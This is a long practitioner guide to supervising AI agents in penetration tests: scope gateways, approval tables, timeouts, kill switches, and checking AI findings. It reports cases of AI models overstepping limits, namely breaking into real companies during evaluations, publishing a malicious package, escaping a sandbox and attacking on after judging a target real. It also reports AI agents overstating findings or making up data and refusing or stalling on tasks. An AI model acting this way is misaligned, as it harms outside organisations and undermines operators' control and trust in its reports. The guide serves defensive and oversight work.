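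Praetorian's *Scanning Policy* describes a deny list in the security firm's Guard platform. When a job joins the queue, the platform compares each target with a fixed list of blocked patterns and refuses the job if one matches. Administrators can also switch off certain types of scan for specific accounts. A check made when the job joins the queue can't catch anything that changes while the job waits. Astra's *OWASP APTS* stresses that a platform must enforce its boundary at runtime as well as during configuration.

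OffSec, a security training company, argues that scope is a yes-or-no question that software should settle before an agent starts weighing its options, with "no" as the default. It wants scope enforced through network rules and restricted credentials, not in a prompt, because an agent that treats potential damage as one factor among many can decide that a promising attack is worth the extra harm. The cumulative risk scores in APTS could lead to the same mistake if a firm used them to decide what is in scope, though they are suited to choosing among permitted actions. APTS seems consistent with OffSec's view of where scope checks belong, since SC-020 requires platforms to enforce the list of allowed actions outside the model.

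Cobalt, which sells an autonomous testing service, keeps a human operator in the loop for "risky or out-of-scope actions". This may only mean that the platform stops and alerts someone. If it means that the operator can approve out-of-scope actions, the operator would be exceeding their authority, because only the client can extend the scope.

This software is needed even when a careful reviewer has already compared the target with the contract, because the target can change before the code runs. If the reviewer approves code at nine in the morning and it runs at two the next morning, a website can start redirecting visitors to another company's server in the meantime. The code will follow the redirect unless something checks each connection. People also misread long numbers, especially after checking dozens in a day. And an agent may contact thousands of addresses in one run, far more than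 anyone could approve individually.

The software has the opposite weakness because it enforces whatever list it receives. If the insurer's IT department supplied an address that it gave up last year, the platform will attack the new owner and log the action as in scope. Only a person who looks up the address will notice the error. A firm needs both checks because they fail for different reasons, and a mistake does harm only if both miss it.

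Firms whose operators work with a chatbot can apply the same idea without buying a platform by sending all test traffic through a gateway that allows only the client's addresses. The limit then applies to every command, whether a person or a model wrote it. The gateway needs testing too. Sprocket Security's *Safety Framework for Autonomous Offensive Security Agents* calls for trying scope controls on targets known to be out of scope before the engagement begins. The framework also disables denial-of-service and data-destroying techniques by default.

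### When tests reached real organisations

In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during security tests. These were tests of the models and had no client, but the models were doing much the same work as a testing agent, and several of the safeguards that failed have equivalents in an ordinary engagement.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during exercises run by the testing firm Irregular. Each exercise gave Claude a fictional company and a piece of secret data to find on another machine. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during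 security tests* (2026). The machines did have internet access, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) traces the error to a misunderstanding between the two firms. On 23 July, Anthropic began the review that found the cases, the earliest of which dated from April.

In the most serious incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real internet domain. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get into the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in through weak passwords and services that required no login. It took credentials and opened a database with several hundred rows of live data. A reviewer could have prevented this by looking up the company's name, or by checking from inside the test environment whether an outside address responded. The reviewer could hardly have predicted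 that, in two of the four runs, the model would conclude that Anthropic had included the real company on purpose.

The second incident began with fictional setup instructions that mentioned a software package nobody had registered. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name in PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Someone reading the instructions beforehand could have noticed that the name was unregistered and changed it. But a check that only compares attack targets with a scope list might well have missed the danger, since the model uploaded a file to a public service and the victims' machines fetched it. A firm that lets its agents download from such libraries should block them from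 uploading.

In the third incident, an internal research model failed to reach its fictional objective, then scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The same connection test would have exposed the open route. Reviewers could not have vetted the addresses before the run because the model had not yet chosen them. A network rule that blocked everything outside the exercise would have stopped the scan at the first address.

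In the first and third incidents, the model turned to the internet after it failed to reach its intended target. A reviewer should therefore confirm that the target is running and that the agent's instructions tell it to stop if it can't get in. The instructions in these exercises may also have contributed, because a model that has been told it has no internet access has some reason to believe that anything it can reach is part of the exercise. An operator makes the same mistake by telling an agent that every machine it finds belongs to the insurer.

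OpenAI's case was different because its models, according to its 21 July announcement, escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A connection test beforehand would therefore probably have shown nothing wrong. A reviewer could still have identified escape as the worst plausible effect and so had a reason to monitor the environment's outgoing traffic from outside it.

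These accounts rely largely on what the companies say about themselves. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. The open connection supports that view, but the four Opus 4.7 runs support it less well because the model kept attacking after it had judged that the system was probably real.

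Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A testing firm could use an agent for years without seeing such a failure, so a clean record is poor evidence that its network limits work. The firm can't count on victims to report intrusions either, since the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed theirs.

Relying on the model to recognise its mistake is also unsafe. The research model stopped once it concluded that the application was real and unrelated to the exercise, but it had already broken in.

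## Who may approve, how fast, and when to escalate

In a client engagement, a person should decide whether an agent goes any further, before it has broken into the wrong system. During office hours, the operator can ask a colleague. But agents also work at night, when the operator may be asleep and the client's contact may be unreachable. The firm therefore has to agree with the client before the test who can approve which actions, and what the agent does if nobody answers.

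### Writing the approval table

An approval table sets out who may make each decision during an engagement and where to escalate a decision that someone isn't entitled to make. OWASP's APTS requires an "Authority Delegation Matrix" from Tier 1 (HO-004) and, from Tier 2, an audit trail of who delegated authority to whom (HO-005). The table below is an example for the insurer's test.

| Person | May authorise | Must pass on |
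|---|---|---|
| Operator | Routine outputs on agreed targets, within agreed limits | Anything that needs elevated review; any doubt about scope |
| Second tester | Outputs that need elevated review, if someone else asked for them | Actions that could do more harm than the client has accepted |
| Engagement lead | Changes of plan within the scope; restarting after a precautionary pause | Changes to targets, methods or hours |
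| Client contact | New targets, methods or hours, if the insurer has delegated that power in writing; restarting after an outage | Systems that belong to another company |
| Legal adviser | What the firm does with data it was never meant to see; contact with an outside owner | Whether the test is worth continuing |

The client contact's role causes the most trouble. Testing firms often deal with an IT manager who runs the claims website but has no authority over the payment server. Before the test, the engagement lead should ask who at the insurer can give approval for each system. If there is a leak, the insurer's own lawyers, not the testing firm's adviser, decide whether the insurer must tell customers or a regulator.

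Each row needs a name, a deputy, a phone number and the hours when that person will answer. The NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Standard*, which governs a UK government scheme for testing firms, makes one team leader accountable for each test and contactable throughout. That's reasonable when a human tester stops work each evening, but nobody can do it alone for an agent that runs day and night for two weeks, so the deputy matters more. The rules of engagement are a good place for these details because the client signs them. FedRAMP's *Penetration Test Guidance*, a draft from the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, puts relevant personnel, incident response and evidence handling in the same template as the test plan.

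The table restricts who may approve an action or restart a test, but anyone should be able to stop one. A junior tester who sees the claims website fail should be able to halt everything without asking, because a needless stop wastes an hour, while the insurer might lose a day's claims if the stop comes too late.

A reviewer can approve a pattern of operations once and let later matches run without asking again, which AWS calls a "persistent trust grant". AWS considers these grants useful for routine work but notes that they change when the human judgement takes place. A grant for "any server that looks similar" leaves the model to decide which servers qualify, so the safest grant in a security test is a short list with an end date, such as permission to log in to six named servers with two test accounts until Friday.

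### Why the requester shouldn't give the elevated review

The person who asked for an output knows what it is supposed to do and tends to read it that way. Suppose an operator tells a model to test "the payments host", meaning a copy of the live server, but the model writes code that targets the live server itself. The operator reads the code, recognises everything he asked for and approves it. A second tester, who has only the code and the signed scope, has to work out which machine the code will hit. The operator also has a deadline and has spent the afternoon on this attack, so he has some reason to want the code approved.

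iasecref's *Orchestration / HITL Approval*, an unsigned reference page, links this idea to the separation of duties in NIST 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Its rule for AI is that an agent can't be its own approver. This is a low bar for a testing firm. An operator who clicks "accept" on his own agent's proposal clears it, even though he chose the goal and wrote the instructions.

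At L2, APTS recommends that the operator be able to modify an action the tool proposes (AL-009). An operator who does so becomes partly the action's author as well as its reviewer, so any elevated review should restart with the edited version.

Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity's *AI Augmented Pentesting Factsheet* promises "senior review under the four-eyes principle", meaning that two people look at the work, for tests that use an autonomous platform called XBOW. The factsheet is marketing, so a client should ask when the second person reviews the work. A senior colleague who reads only the final report can still correct a severity rating, but it is too late to prevent an outage during the test.

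A consultant who works alone can't provide elevated review. With the client's consent, he could pay a tester at another firm to do it or leave out the actions that need it. A second model doesn't solve the problem, because it may make the same mistakes as the first and can't be held accountable to the insurer for the decision.

### Fifteen minutes to answer

HO-001 requires approval gates at L1 and L2. HO-003, "Decision Timeout and Default-Safe Behavior", covers what happens when nobody responds at a gate. According to Astra, it allows 15 minutes for decisions on exploitation and lateral movement, and a legal trigger requires an immediate stop that preserves the evidence. HO-001 and HO-003 are both in Tier 1. Astra is a vendor paraphrasing the standard, so a firm should check the figures against OWASP's text before writing them into a contract.

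A reviewer can compare an address with the scope and read a short command in fifteen minutes, but the six-step review of attack code, which includes a trial on a test system, takes longer. Code that might run on a live server at night should therefore go through its trial during the day, so that the reviewer only has to confirm the target, the time and the file's fingerprint. At night, the reviewer should usually reject code that the agent has just written.

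The platform should also treat an unanswered request as a refusal, because the reviewer may be asleep, out of signal or unsure. If silence counted as approval, the least supervised actions would run when nobody was available to deal with the consequences, and an agent could get anything approved by sending requests faster than people can answer them. A mistaken refusal also does less harm than a mistaken approval, since the agent can retry a refused login in the morning but the firm can't take back a duplicated payment.

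General guidance on AI agents is similar. Microsoft's *Approval workflows* tutorial adds "escalate" to the usual outcomes of "allow" and "deny", and the agent must pause until a person responds or the time runs out. Under iasecref, an expired request fails safe and is denied. SC-006 in APTS requires a workflow with three outcomes, "Automated", "Approval" and "Prohibited". The prohibited class is useful at night because it prevents a tired engagement lead from approving an action that nobody at the firm has the right to allow.

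Refusal makes things worse when an agent is trying to undo an approved change. Suppose the agent has changed a setting on the insurer's server and now asks to change it back. If nobody answers and the platform refuses, the server stays altered until morning. "Default-safe" is therefore a better rule than "always refuse". The reviewer who approves a change should approve its reversal at the same time, so that the agent can undo it without waiting for an answer.

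Refusal by default has drawbacks. A real attacker doesn't wait 15 minutes before moving to the next machine, and in a red team exercise the delay gives the client's defenders extra time. The agent may also lose its access while it waits. A firm concerned about this can agree on more moves in advance, or schedule the risky stages for when a reviewer is at work. Approving requests faster is a poor remedy, particularly if the reviewer has already answered forty that night.

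### When to escalate

The table below lists six events that should take a decision out of the operator's hands.

| Trigger | What the operator does at once | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can confirm who owns a target | Holds every action against it, including scans | The client contact, with proof of ownership, or the outside owner |
| The test reaches personal data unexpectedly | Stops opening records and keeps only enough evidence to prove access | The engagement lead and legal adviser, with the insurer |
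| Signs of a real intruder | Stops the test, saves the logs and phones the client contact | The insurer's incident team |
| A service slows down or fails | Stops all testing, then looks for the cause | The client contact, once the service has recovered |
| A critical weakness that attackers could use now | Stops demonstrating it and tells the client the same day | The insurer, which can repair or disconnect the system |
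| A request outside the rules of engagement | Refuses it | Whoever can amend the rules for the insurer, in writing |

APTS has mandatory Tier 1 requirements for most of these, covering unexpected findings (HO-011), breaches of an impact threshold (HO-012), uncertainty about scope (HO-013) and legal or compliance triggers (HO-014). Their titles don't limit them to particular autonomy levels, so they seem to apply even where the approval gates of HO-001 don't.

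HO-013 ties escalation to confidence, which suggests that an agent should ask for help when it isn't sure a target is in scope. That rule is useful, but it relies on the agent's judgement. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after judging that the system was probably real, and a model can also be confidently wrong. A server that isn't on the client's list should count as out of scope even if the model is sure it's in scope.

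Personal data needs a quick decision because some laws set short deadlines for reporting a breach. The operator shouldn't ask a model hosted by another company to summarise what the agent found, since that would disclose the records a second time. He should write down which records the agent opened and when, and let the legal adviser decide how long to keep any copies.

An intruder is harder to recognise because the firm's own agents leave much the same traces. If the operator finds an unfamiliar account on the payment server, he should stop the test while he checks whether one of those agents created it, as further activity could overwrite evidence that the insurer's investigators need. He should phone the insurer rather than email, because an intruder may be reading its mail.

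A weakness can be urgent even if nobody has broken in. If the claims website has a flaw that criminals are already exploiting elsewhere, the insurer shouldn't have to wait three weeks for the report to learn about it. The warning may go out before the operator has finished gathering evidence, so it should distinguish what he has confirmed from what he only suspects.

Requests outside the rules may come from the client's own staff. A manager at the insurer might ask the testers to "have a quick look" at the pension scheme's server, which belongs to a separate trust. The operator should refuse, even though the request is friendly. A page or file on the target's server may also contain a claim that an administrator has authorised further access, and an agent might believe it. APTS has Tier 1 requirements for rejecting such claims (MR-005) and for resisting attempts to get a platform to widen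 its scope (MR-010). A real approval should reach the platform only through the channel the firm set up for it.

### Stopping the test

APTS distinguishes between a graceful pause (HO-006), which preserves the platform's state so that work can resume, and an immediate kill switch (HO-008), which records the state during shutdown. A pause is appropriate when the operator needs to check who owns a server. If the claims website is failing, the operator needs the kill switch, and then needs the recorded state to find out what the agent left half finished.

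SC-009 sets time limits for the kill switch, reportedly 5 seconds for one stage and 60 seconds for the other. The shorter limit is presumably for blocking new actions and the longer one for shutting down whatever is still running. Stopping the platform doesn't necessarily stop its effects, because a slow database query may keep running on the insurer's server after the agent that sent it has stopped.

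People are slow to notice trouble, so some stops have to be automatic. SC-010 requires health checks and an automatic halt from Tier 1. In Astra's example of an exploitation phase, any sign that testing is degrading a service must trigger the kill switch immediately. How soon that happens depends on how often the health checks run. If they run every 30 seconds, as OWASP suggests for critical systems, a fault can go unnoticed for 30 seconds before the 60-second limit begins. A careless test can do considerable damage to a payment server in those 90 seconds.

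SC-012 adds a "Network-Level Circuit Breaker", which, judging by its title, cuts the platform's traffic at the network. This would work even if the agent or the platform had stopped responding to commands. The circuit breaker and an external watchdog that notifies the operator (SC-017) are mandatory only from Tier 2, so a platform that claims Tier 1 may depend entirely on its own software to stop itself.

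### A request at 02:10

Suppose the insurer allows testing from ten at night until five in the morning. An agent with approved access to the claims web server finds a stored password that also seems to work on a second server, which is in scope. Logging in would be lateral movement with captured credentials, so it needs elevated review.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | The agent asks to log in. The platform holds the action and alerts the operator and the second tester. |
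| 02:15 | Nobody has answered. The platform phones both of them. |
| 02:20 | The platform phones the engagement lead, who doesn't pick up. |
| 02:25 | The 15 minutes run out. The platform refuses the login, records that the request expired, and pauses the agent. |
| 07:30 | The operator sees the alerts and checks that the web server is healthy and the agent did nothing after 02:25. |
| 09:15 | The operator submits a new request. The second tester looks up the target again and reviews the action. |
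| 22:00 | The testing window reopens. The agent logs in with both testers at work. |

The platform alerts the second tester at 02:10 because the operator couldn't have approved this login alone. The later calls don't extend the deadline. If each one added another 15 minutes, the request would still be open at 02:50, and the engagement lead might approve it half awake without knowing what had happened since.

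Pausing everything, including the agent's approved work on the first server, is safer unless the firm can show that someone is watching. Three people have failed to answer, so there is probably nobody to respond to an alarm either. If the claims website had slowed down at 02:18, the platform should have stopped the test then, without waiting for the window to close.

The refusal has to cover the second server, not only the exact command. Otherwise the agent could reword its request or reach the same server through a different account. In the morning, the operator needs a fresh approval because the old request describes the server as it was at 02:10. The insurer's staff may since have changed the password or moved a live service onto the server.

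The firm has lost just over two and a half hours of testing to the pause, which matters in a one-week test. It can avoid such losses by arranging a night shift, though APTS recommends round-the-clock cover and shift handovers rather than requiring them (HO-019). If time runs out before anyone tests the second server, the report should list it as untested, because a reader could easily assume that a server it doesn't mention was secure.

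### The client's say in regulated financial tests

An ordinary client may have nobody suitable to phone at 02:20, but the UK's scheme for testing important financial firms requires each tested firm to set up a "control group". The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* (2024) makes this group responsible for managing the test and its risks through every phase. The group should consist of a few senior people with the authority to take relevant decisions, which presumably include pausing the test.

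Its members come from the top of the firm's chain for escalating security incidents, and they are the only staff who know about the test, so the defenders get realistic practice. If the insurer's night shift spots the agent and raises the alarm, the alert moves up the chain until it reaches someone who knows the attack is a test and can stop the defenders from disconnecting the payment system.

The tested firm approves the attack scenarios in advance and agrees a risk management process with the testers, who report regularly on what they have done. The control group must immediately tell the regulator if it has significant concerns about the technical work or suspects that the test is no longer secret. If a supplier runs an important system, someone from the supplier may have to join the control group.

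A small group makes it easier to keep the test secret but harder to find someone available to approve work. The Bank of England wants the group as small as possible, usually with only one expert for each system under test, and the coordinator needs the regulator's approval to add or remove a member. A firm that discovers in the middle of the night that its only payment expert is on holiday can't quickly bring in someone else, so the group should arrange night cover at the start. Clients outside the scheme could easily copy its best feature by making sure at least one person who knows about the test has the authority to make decisions about it.

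### Should any test run without approvals?

A fully autonomous platform might not have requested approval at 02:10. CREST's Annex B excludes fully autonomous offensive AI, according to Kucinic, while APTS includes L4 with conditions. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also holds that an AI testing system must not be fully autonomous, and that it must have an emergency stop and mandatory human approval for ambiguous or high-risk actions.

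APTS requires authorisation for each autonomy level and for moves between levels (AL-025). After an incident, it requires an investigation and possibly a change of level (AL-026). Astra adds that no platform should skip levels. In Tier 3, most of the requirements that describe L4 itself are recommendations, but verifying containment at L3 and L4 is mandatory (AL-028). This leaves a gap at L3 because a platform can carry out complete attack chains at Tier 2 without having met AL-028, although a separate Tier 2 requirement covers the integrity of its sandbox.

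The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Even an L4 platform should stop and request approval before an irreversible action. "Excludes" could mean that accredited firms mustn't use fully autonomous attack, or only that the accreditation doesn't cover it. Under the second reading, a firm could sell such a service alongside its accredited work. A client should ask for the exact wording of the exclusion and of PT-AI.1, the annex's first requirement.

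People still disagree about whether setting an agent's limits in advance counts as supervising what it later does within them. SecuritySenses' *A Discussion on OWASP Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard (APTS)* (2026), which introduces an interview with the APTS lead Jinson Varghese, treats control, not capability, as the core challenge of autonomous testing. On that view, well-enforced limits can replace approvals and work faster than any reviewer. But limits only help if they hold. In Anthropic's cases they didn't, and a person approving each step would have had a chance to notice when the agent began scanning strangers' machines.

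Both sides have a commercial interest, since Astra, which co-leads APTS, sells an autonomous platform and many of CREST's members sell human testers' time. Neither side has published incident rates at different levels of autonomy, which would do more to settle the question than either side's position. Until someone does, CREST's caution seems right for production systems. L4 is easier to justify on an isolated copy with no real data, where the firm can rebuild whatever the agent breaks.

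Contracts should describe what a person approves instead of relying on the names of autonomy levels. In one guide, Astra calls L2 "Supervised" and L3 "Semi-Autonomous". In another, L2 is "Semi-Autonomous" and L3 is "Supervised Autonomous". An insurer that asked for a "semi-autonomous" test could therefore get a tool that proposes each action and waits, or one that runs a whole attack chain unattended. The Cloud Security Alliance also wants the contract and the insurance policies to cover liability for the AI's autonomous actions, since after an incident there may be no approval on record and nobody who accepts having made the decision.

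## Reviewing findings and reports before the client relies on them

When the insurer's test ends, the firm has a list of candidate findings, which are weaknesses that the AI tool has flagged but nobody has confirmed. Errors in this list can't crash a server, but they can still do harm, because the insurer will spend money repairing whatever weaknesses the firm reports and may stop worrying about any system the report clears.

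### How often AI findings are false

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten professional testers and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in the same live university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The Stanford-led team built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, which directs a changing group of smaller agents and uses a triage module to check that each submission is relevant and reproducible. The team ran two versions of ARTEMIS with different underlying models and counted only the first ten hours of each, to match the time the people had.

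| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten human testers, added together | 71 | 69 (97%) |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 (55%) |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 (57%) |
| CyAgent, a research agent, with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 (57%) |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 (80%) |

Eight of the ten people submitted no false findings. Three other agents submitted nothing because two refused the task and one stalled. The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall on a score that rewards severe and technically difficult findings. A tool can therefore outscore most professionals and still need more checking than most of them.

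The samples are small. With 11 submissions, one more false finding changes the rate by nine percentage points. The models also date from 2025, and current ones may well make fewer mistakes.

One of ARTEMIS's mistakes was to report that default passwords had let it into some systems. It did so because the servers had answered with the code that normally signals success, but the logins had failed and the servers were sending it back to the login page. Anyone using a browser would have noticed, but the triage module let the reports through.

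Attackers have also had trouble with unreliable AI findings. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and left 80 to 90% of the tactical work to Claude. Claude's reports frequently overstated its findings and occasionally included made-up data. The attackers had to check every result because some of the reported credentials didn't work and some of the "critical discoveries" were public information.

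Anthropic is describing its own product and gives no error rate. The attackers could also detect a false password more easily than the insurer, because it would fail when they tried it. The insurer wouldn't try a password from a report, but would change it and perhaps rebuild the server. In one of Anthropic's examples, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving one to four hours of the model's work, which is enough time to read a summary but rarely enough to reproduce anything.

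The curl project shows what happens when people send findings without checking them. curl is a free program for transferring data, and strangers send its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reports of possible security flaws. For years the project paid up to $10,000 for each real flaw. Stenberg once estimated that one report in six was real, but according to LWN, a Linux news site, he later put it at one in 20 or 30 as AI-written reports increased. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that in January 2026 the project had received 20 submissions since the start of the year. None described a vulnerability, though some described ordinary bugs.

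curl stopped paying bounties at the end of that month. Even then, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a Swedish news report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. The share of real reports has since recovered. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a later post by Stenberg, puts it at about 15 to 16% since March 2026, although nearly every report now shows signs of AI assistance. The project had ended its bounties and the models had improved in the meantime, so it's hard to tell which change mattered more.

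More than four in five of those reports still turn out not to be vulnerabilities. curl's maintainers have to check the reports themselves because the senders are strangers with no duty to check them first. A testing firm that forwards unchecked findings leaves the same work to a client who is paying for the test.

### Five checks on one finding

Suppose the tool reports that one of the insurer's storage servers accepts the manufacturer's default password, and that an attacker could use the password to read every claim on the server. The reviewer can check this finding in five steps.

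1. Reproduce the weakness from a clean start. The reviewer opens a new session, without saved logins or settings from the agent's run, and follows only the steps in the draft finding. This can reveal that the test itself created the weakness, for example because the agent had reset the password earlier. If the repeat fails, the insurer may simply have repaired the server in the meantime, so the reviewer should ask before rejecting the finding.

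2. Show that an attacker can reach it. Testers often start from a position that outsiders don't have. In the study by Lin and colleagues, five of the network's 12 sections were accessible only through a VPN, a private connection, and every participant had a student-level account. If the storage server answers only to machines in the insurer's head office, an attacker has to get into that network first, and the finding should state this.

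3. Rule out other explanations. The simplest method is to repeat the attempt with something that ought to fail. If the server responds in the same way to a deliberately wrong password, the original response proved nothing. This would have exposed ARTEMIS's false logins. The server might also be a decoy that the insurer's defenders set up to attract intruders, a problem that OWASP covers in a Tier 2 requirement on deceptive logins (MR-015). If the finding concerns exposed data, the reviewer should check that the data isn't already public.

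4. Rate the severity in the client's setting. A default password matters far more on a server full of medical claims than on one full of brochures, and the model may not know which kind it has found. Ethiack's *OWASP Top 10 Report*, a testing vendor's documentation, recommends ranking repairs by more than a CVSS score. It adds EPSS, an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit a weakness soon, and KEV, a US government list of weaknesses they already exploit. A "medium" finding can turn out to be urgent on these measures. Both cover only publicly catalogued weaknesses, however, so they can't help with a flaw in the insurer's own code.

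5. Tie every claim in the report to stored evidence. This finding makes at least three claims: the password works, the server holds insurance claims, and an attacker could read all of them. A recorded login supports the first and one redacted record supports the second. The third needs something else, such as a list of the account's permissions. If nobody checked those, the report should claim access only to the record that the tester opened.

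Reproducing a finding on a live system means acting on that system again, so it needs the same review as the original command. Some findings are too dangerous to reproduce there. For example, if the agent made the payment server send a dummy payment twice, the reviewer can repeat the test on an isolated copy or rely on the recorded evidence, and should record in the report which method was used.

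The fifth step also applies to the executive summary. When a model condenses ten pages into one paragraph, a single exposed record can become "customer data was exposed", and some of the insurer's directors will read only the summary.

### What a second reproduction changes

Suppose the tool produces 200 candidate findings, of which 30 are real (15%, close to curl's recent rate). If the reviewer accepts 95% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones, the report will contain, on average, 28.5 real findings and 17 false ones. The reviewer has judged about nine candidates in ten correctly, but 37% of the findings in the report are false because the tool produced almost six false candidates for every real one.

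The general formula is:

share of accepted findings that are false = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + ap]

Here p is the share of candidates that are real, a is the share of real candidates the reviewer accepts, and f is the share of false candidates the reviewer accepts.

A second person then checks each finding that the first reviewer passed. The table compares two versions of this step. In one, the second person tries to reproduce the finding from a clean start and is as accurate as the first reviewer. In the other, he only looks at the same screenshots and text, and accepts half of the false findings that the first reviewer passed.

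| Stage | Real findings left | False findings left | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 30 | 170 | 85% |
| After the first review | 28.5 | 17 | 37% |
| After a second, independent reproduction | 27.1 | 1.7 | 6% |
| After a second look at the same evidence | 27.1 | 8.5 | 24% |

The difference between the last two rows comes entirely from whether the two people judge independently. If both rely on the same misleading screenshot, they'll tend to make the same mistake. "What an operator's judgement can and cannot catch" discusses why a model's plausible text is so persuasive.

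Security Arsenal's *APEX · evidence doctrine*, the testing firm's account of its own rules, counts a screenshot and a paragraph as too little evidence, because a model can write convincingly about a weakness that doesn't exist. The firm wants code that a second person runs. This is a better standard, but a model may have written the code too, and a careless script can print "success" whatever the server returns. The second person should read the script and also run it against a system known not to have the weakness. If the script reports the weakness there too, the script is faulty.

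A second reproduction can wrongly reject real weaknesses. In this example, the two steps together reject about three of the 30. Each is a false negative introduced by the firm, because the tool had already found the problem. The firm can limit the harm by keeping rejected candidates with the reason for each, and by telling the client about serious ones that it could neither confirm nor rule out.

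The other drawback is the time required. At an hour per reproduction, the second person needs about 45 hours, more than a normal working week. That is much less than the 200 hours needed to reproduce every candidate, but it may be more than the insurer has paid for.

A tool that produces fewer false candidates makes the reviewer's job much easier. In the next table, the reviewer and the number of candidates (200) stay the same, but the share that are real changes.

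| Share of candidates that are real | Real findings passed | False findings passed | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (curl at one in 20) | 9.5 | 19 | 67% |
| 15% (the example above) | 28.5 | 17 | 37% |
| 55% (ARTEMIS with GPT-5) | 104.5 | 9 | 8% |
| 82% (ARTEMIS with a mix of models) | 155.8 | 3.6 | 2% |

The last two rows are probably too optimistic. ARTEMIS's rates cover only the candidates left after its triage module had removed the weaker ones. Errors that survive a filter are likely to be harder for a person to spot, so the reviewer might accept more than 10% of them.

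### What automatic validators can prove

Autonomous platforms such as XBOW and Cobalt use automatic validators to remove false positives before anyone reports them. Cobalt describes a stage that probes each candidate finding "to confirm or reject it with concrete evidence". The value of this confirmation depends on what the validator checks for.

The best validators check for an effect that could hardly happen by accident. Suppose someone places a random secret in one test customer's record before the test, and the agent logs in as a different test customer. If the agent can produce the secret, it read a record it shouldn't have been able to open, even if its explanation is muddled. A validator that checks only for a common sign of success, such as a response code, can repeat ARTEMIS's mistake. A second language model's review of the first one's notes is also weak evidence, because it covers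 only what the first model recorded. A client should therefore ask what counts as confirmation for each type of weakness.

Business-logic flaws, which let someone break a rule of the business while the software works as its programmers intended, are harder for a validator to confirm. Suppose the insurer's website lets a customer submit the same repair bill under two policies. Every request is valid and exposes no secrets. Whether this is a weakness depends on the insurer's rules, since two policies can legitimately share the cost of one repair. If someone writes down that the insurer must never pay a bill twice in full, a validator can test for that. It can't determine on its own whether the insurer has such a rule, and many rules of this kind are unwritten and known only to the claims staff.

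A person who knows the client also has to judge severity, because validators don't determine it. The planted secret proves that one customer can read another's record, but it doesn't show whether the record contains a diagnosis or only a preferred language, or whether the insurer would notice someone copying thousands of records.

A validator can test only the candidate findings it receives, so it cannot catch a weakness that the agent missed. It may also discard a real weakness that appears only at certain times or with certain accounts. A vendor that advertises "no false positives" may have achieved this partly by discarding anything difficult to prove.

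### Repair advice

The insurer will apply the firm's repair advice to live systems, probably after the testers have left and can no longer stop any damage. Bad advice can do as much damage as a bad command, so repair advice needs elevated review even when the finding behind it is well supported.

Generally sound advice can be wrong for a particular client. A model might suggest locking an account after three failed logins to stop attackers from guessing passwords. That may be fine on an internal system for a dozen administrators, but on the claims website it would let a stranger lock out any customer whose email address he knows.

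A model's patch can also be too narrow. If it blocks only the exact input used in the proof of concept, the same flaw may still be open through another page. The firm will then mark the finding "fixed" if its retest repeats only the original proof of concept, because that attack will now fail.

The reviewer should check that the advice removes the cause of the weakness and suits the software version the insurer runs. The reviewer also needs to find out what else depends on the setting being changed, and how to reverse the change if it goes wrong. Another penetration tester may not be the best person for this, because breaking into a payment server is a different skill from keeping one running. Someone who administers such systems is more likely to know that a suggested upgrade will break the nightly transfer to the bank.

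If the advice is code, someone should run it on a test copy of the application, along with the application's own tests. Lin and colleagues describe ARTEMIS as capable of proposing "actionable patches", but in their comparison they scored the weaknesses each participant found, not the patches. If the firm hasn't tested a repair, it should tell the client and recommend testing it before using it on a live system.

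Many clients test every change before making it, including those a testing firm recommends, and their tests will catch some errors. But smaller companies often hire a testing firm because they have no specialists of their own, and even large companies hurry when a weakness is rated critical.

### When the report claims "nothing found"

A reviewer can try to reproduce a reported weakness, but "We tested the login and found no weaknesses" leaves nothing to reproduce. The same sentence would appear whether the tool ran a thousand tests or lost its connection after the first. The reviewer therefore has to check the raw logs to see what the tool attempted, because the model's summary may describe what it planned to do instead of what it did.

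Lin and colleagues compared AI agents with ten people on a network of about 8,000 machines, and their results give several reasons for caution. Codex signalled that it had finished in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent in just under two hours. ARTEMIS kept going, but it often moved on too soon. Eight of the ten people found a serious flaw in a remote-control device that let them run commands on a Windows machine. ARTEMIS examined the same device but missed the flaw and reported only minor misconfigurations. A log would have recorded the device as "tested", and the findings would have seemed to confirm this.

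The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses that people had found but it had missed. With the hints, it found each of them at least once, so it seems to have had the technical ability but failed to identify where to look. The more findings it submitted in these trials, the less likely it was to have found the right one. A long list of minor findings is therefore poor evidence that a tool has examined a system thoroughly.

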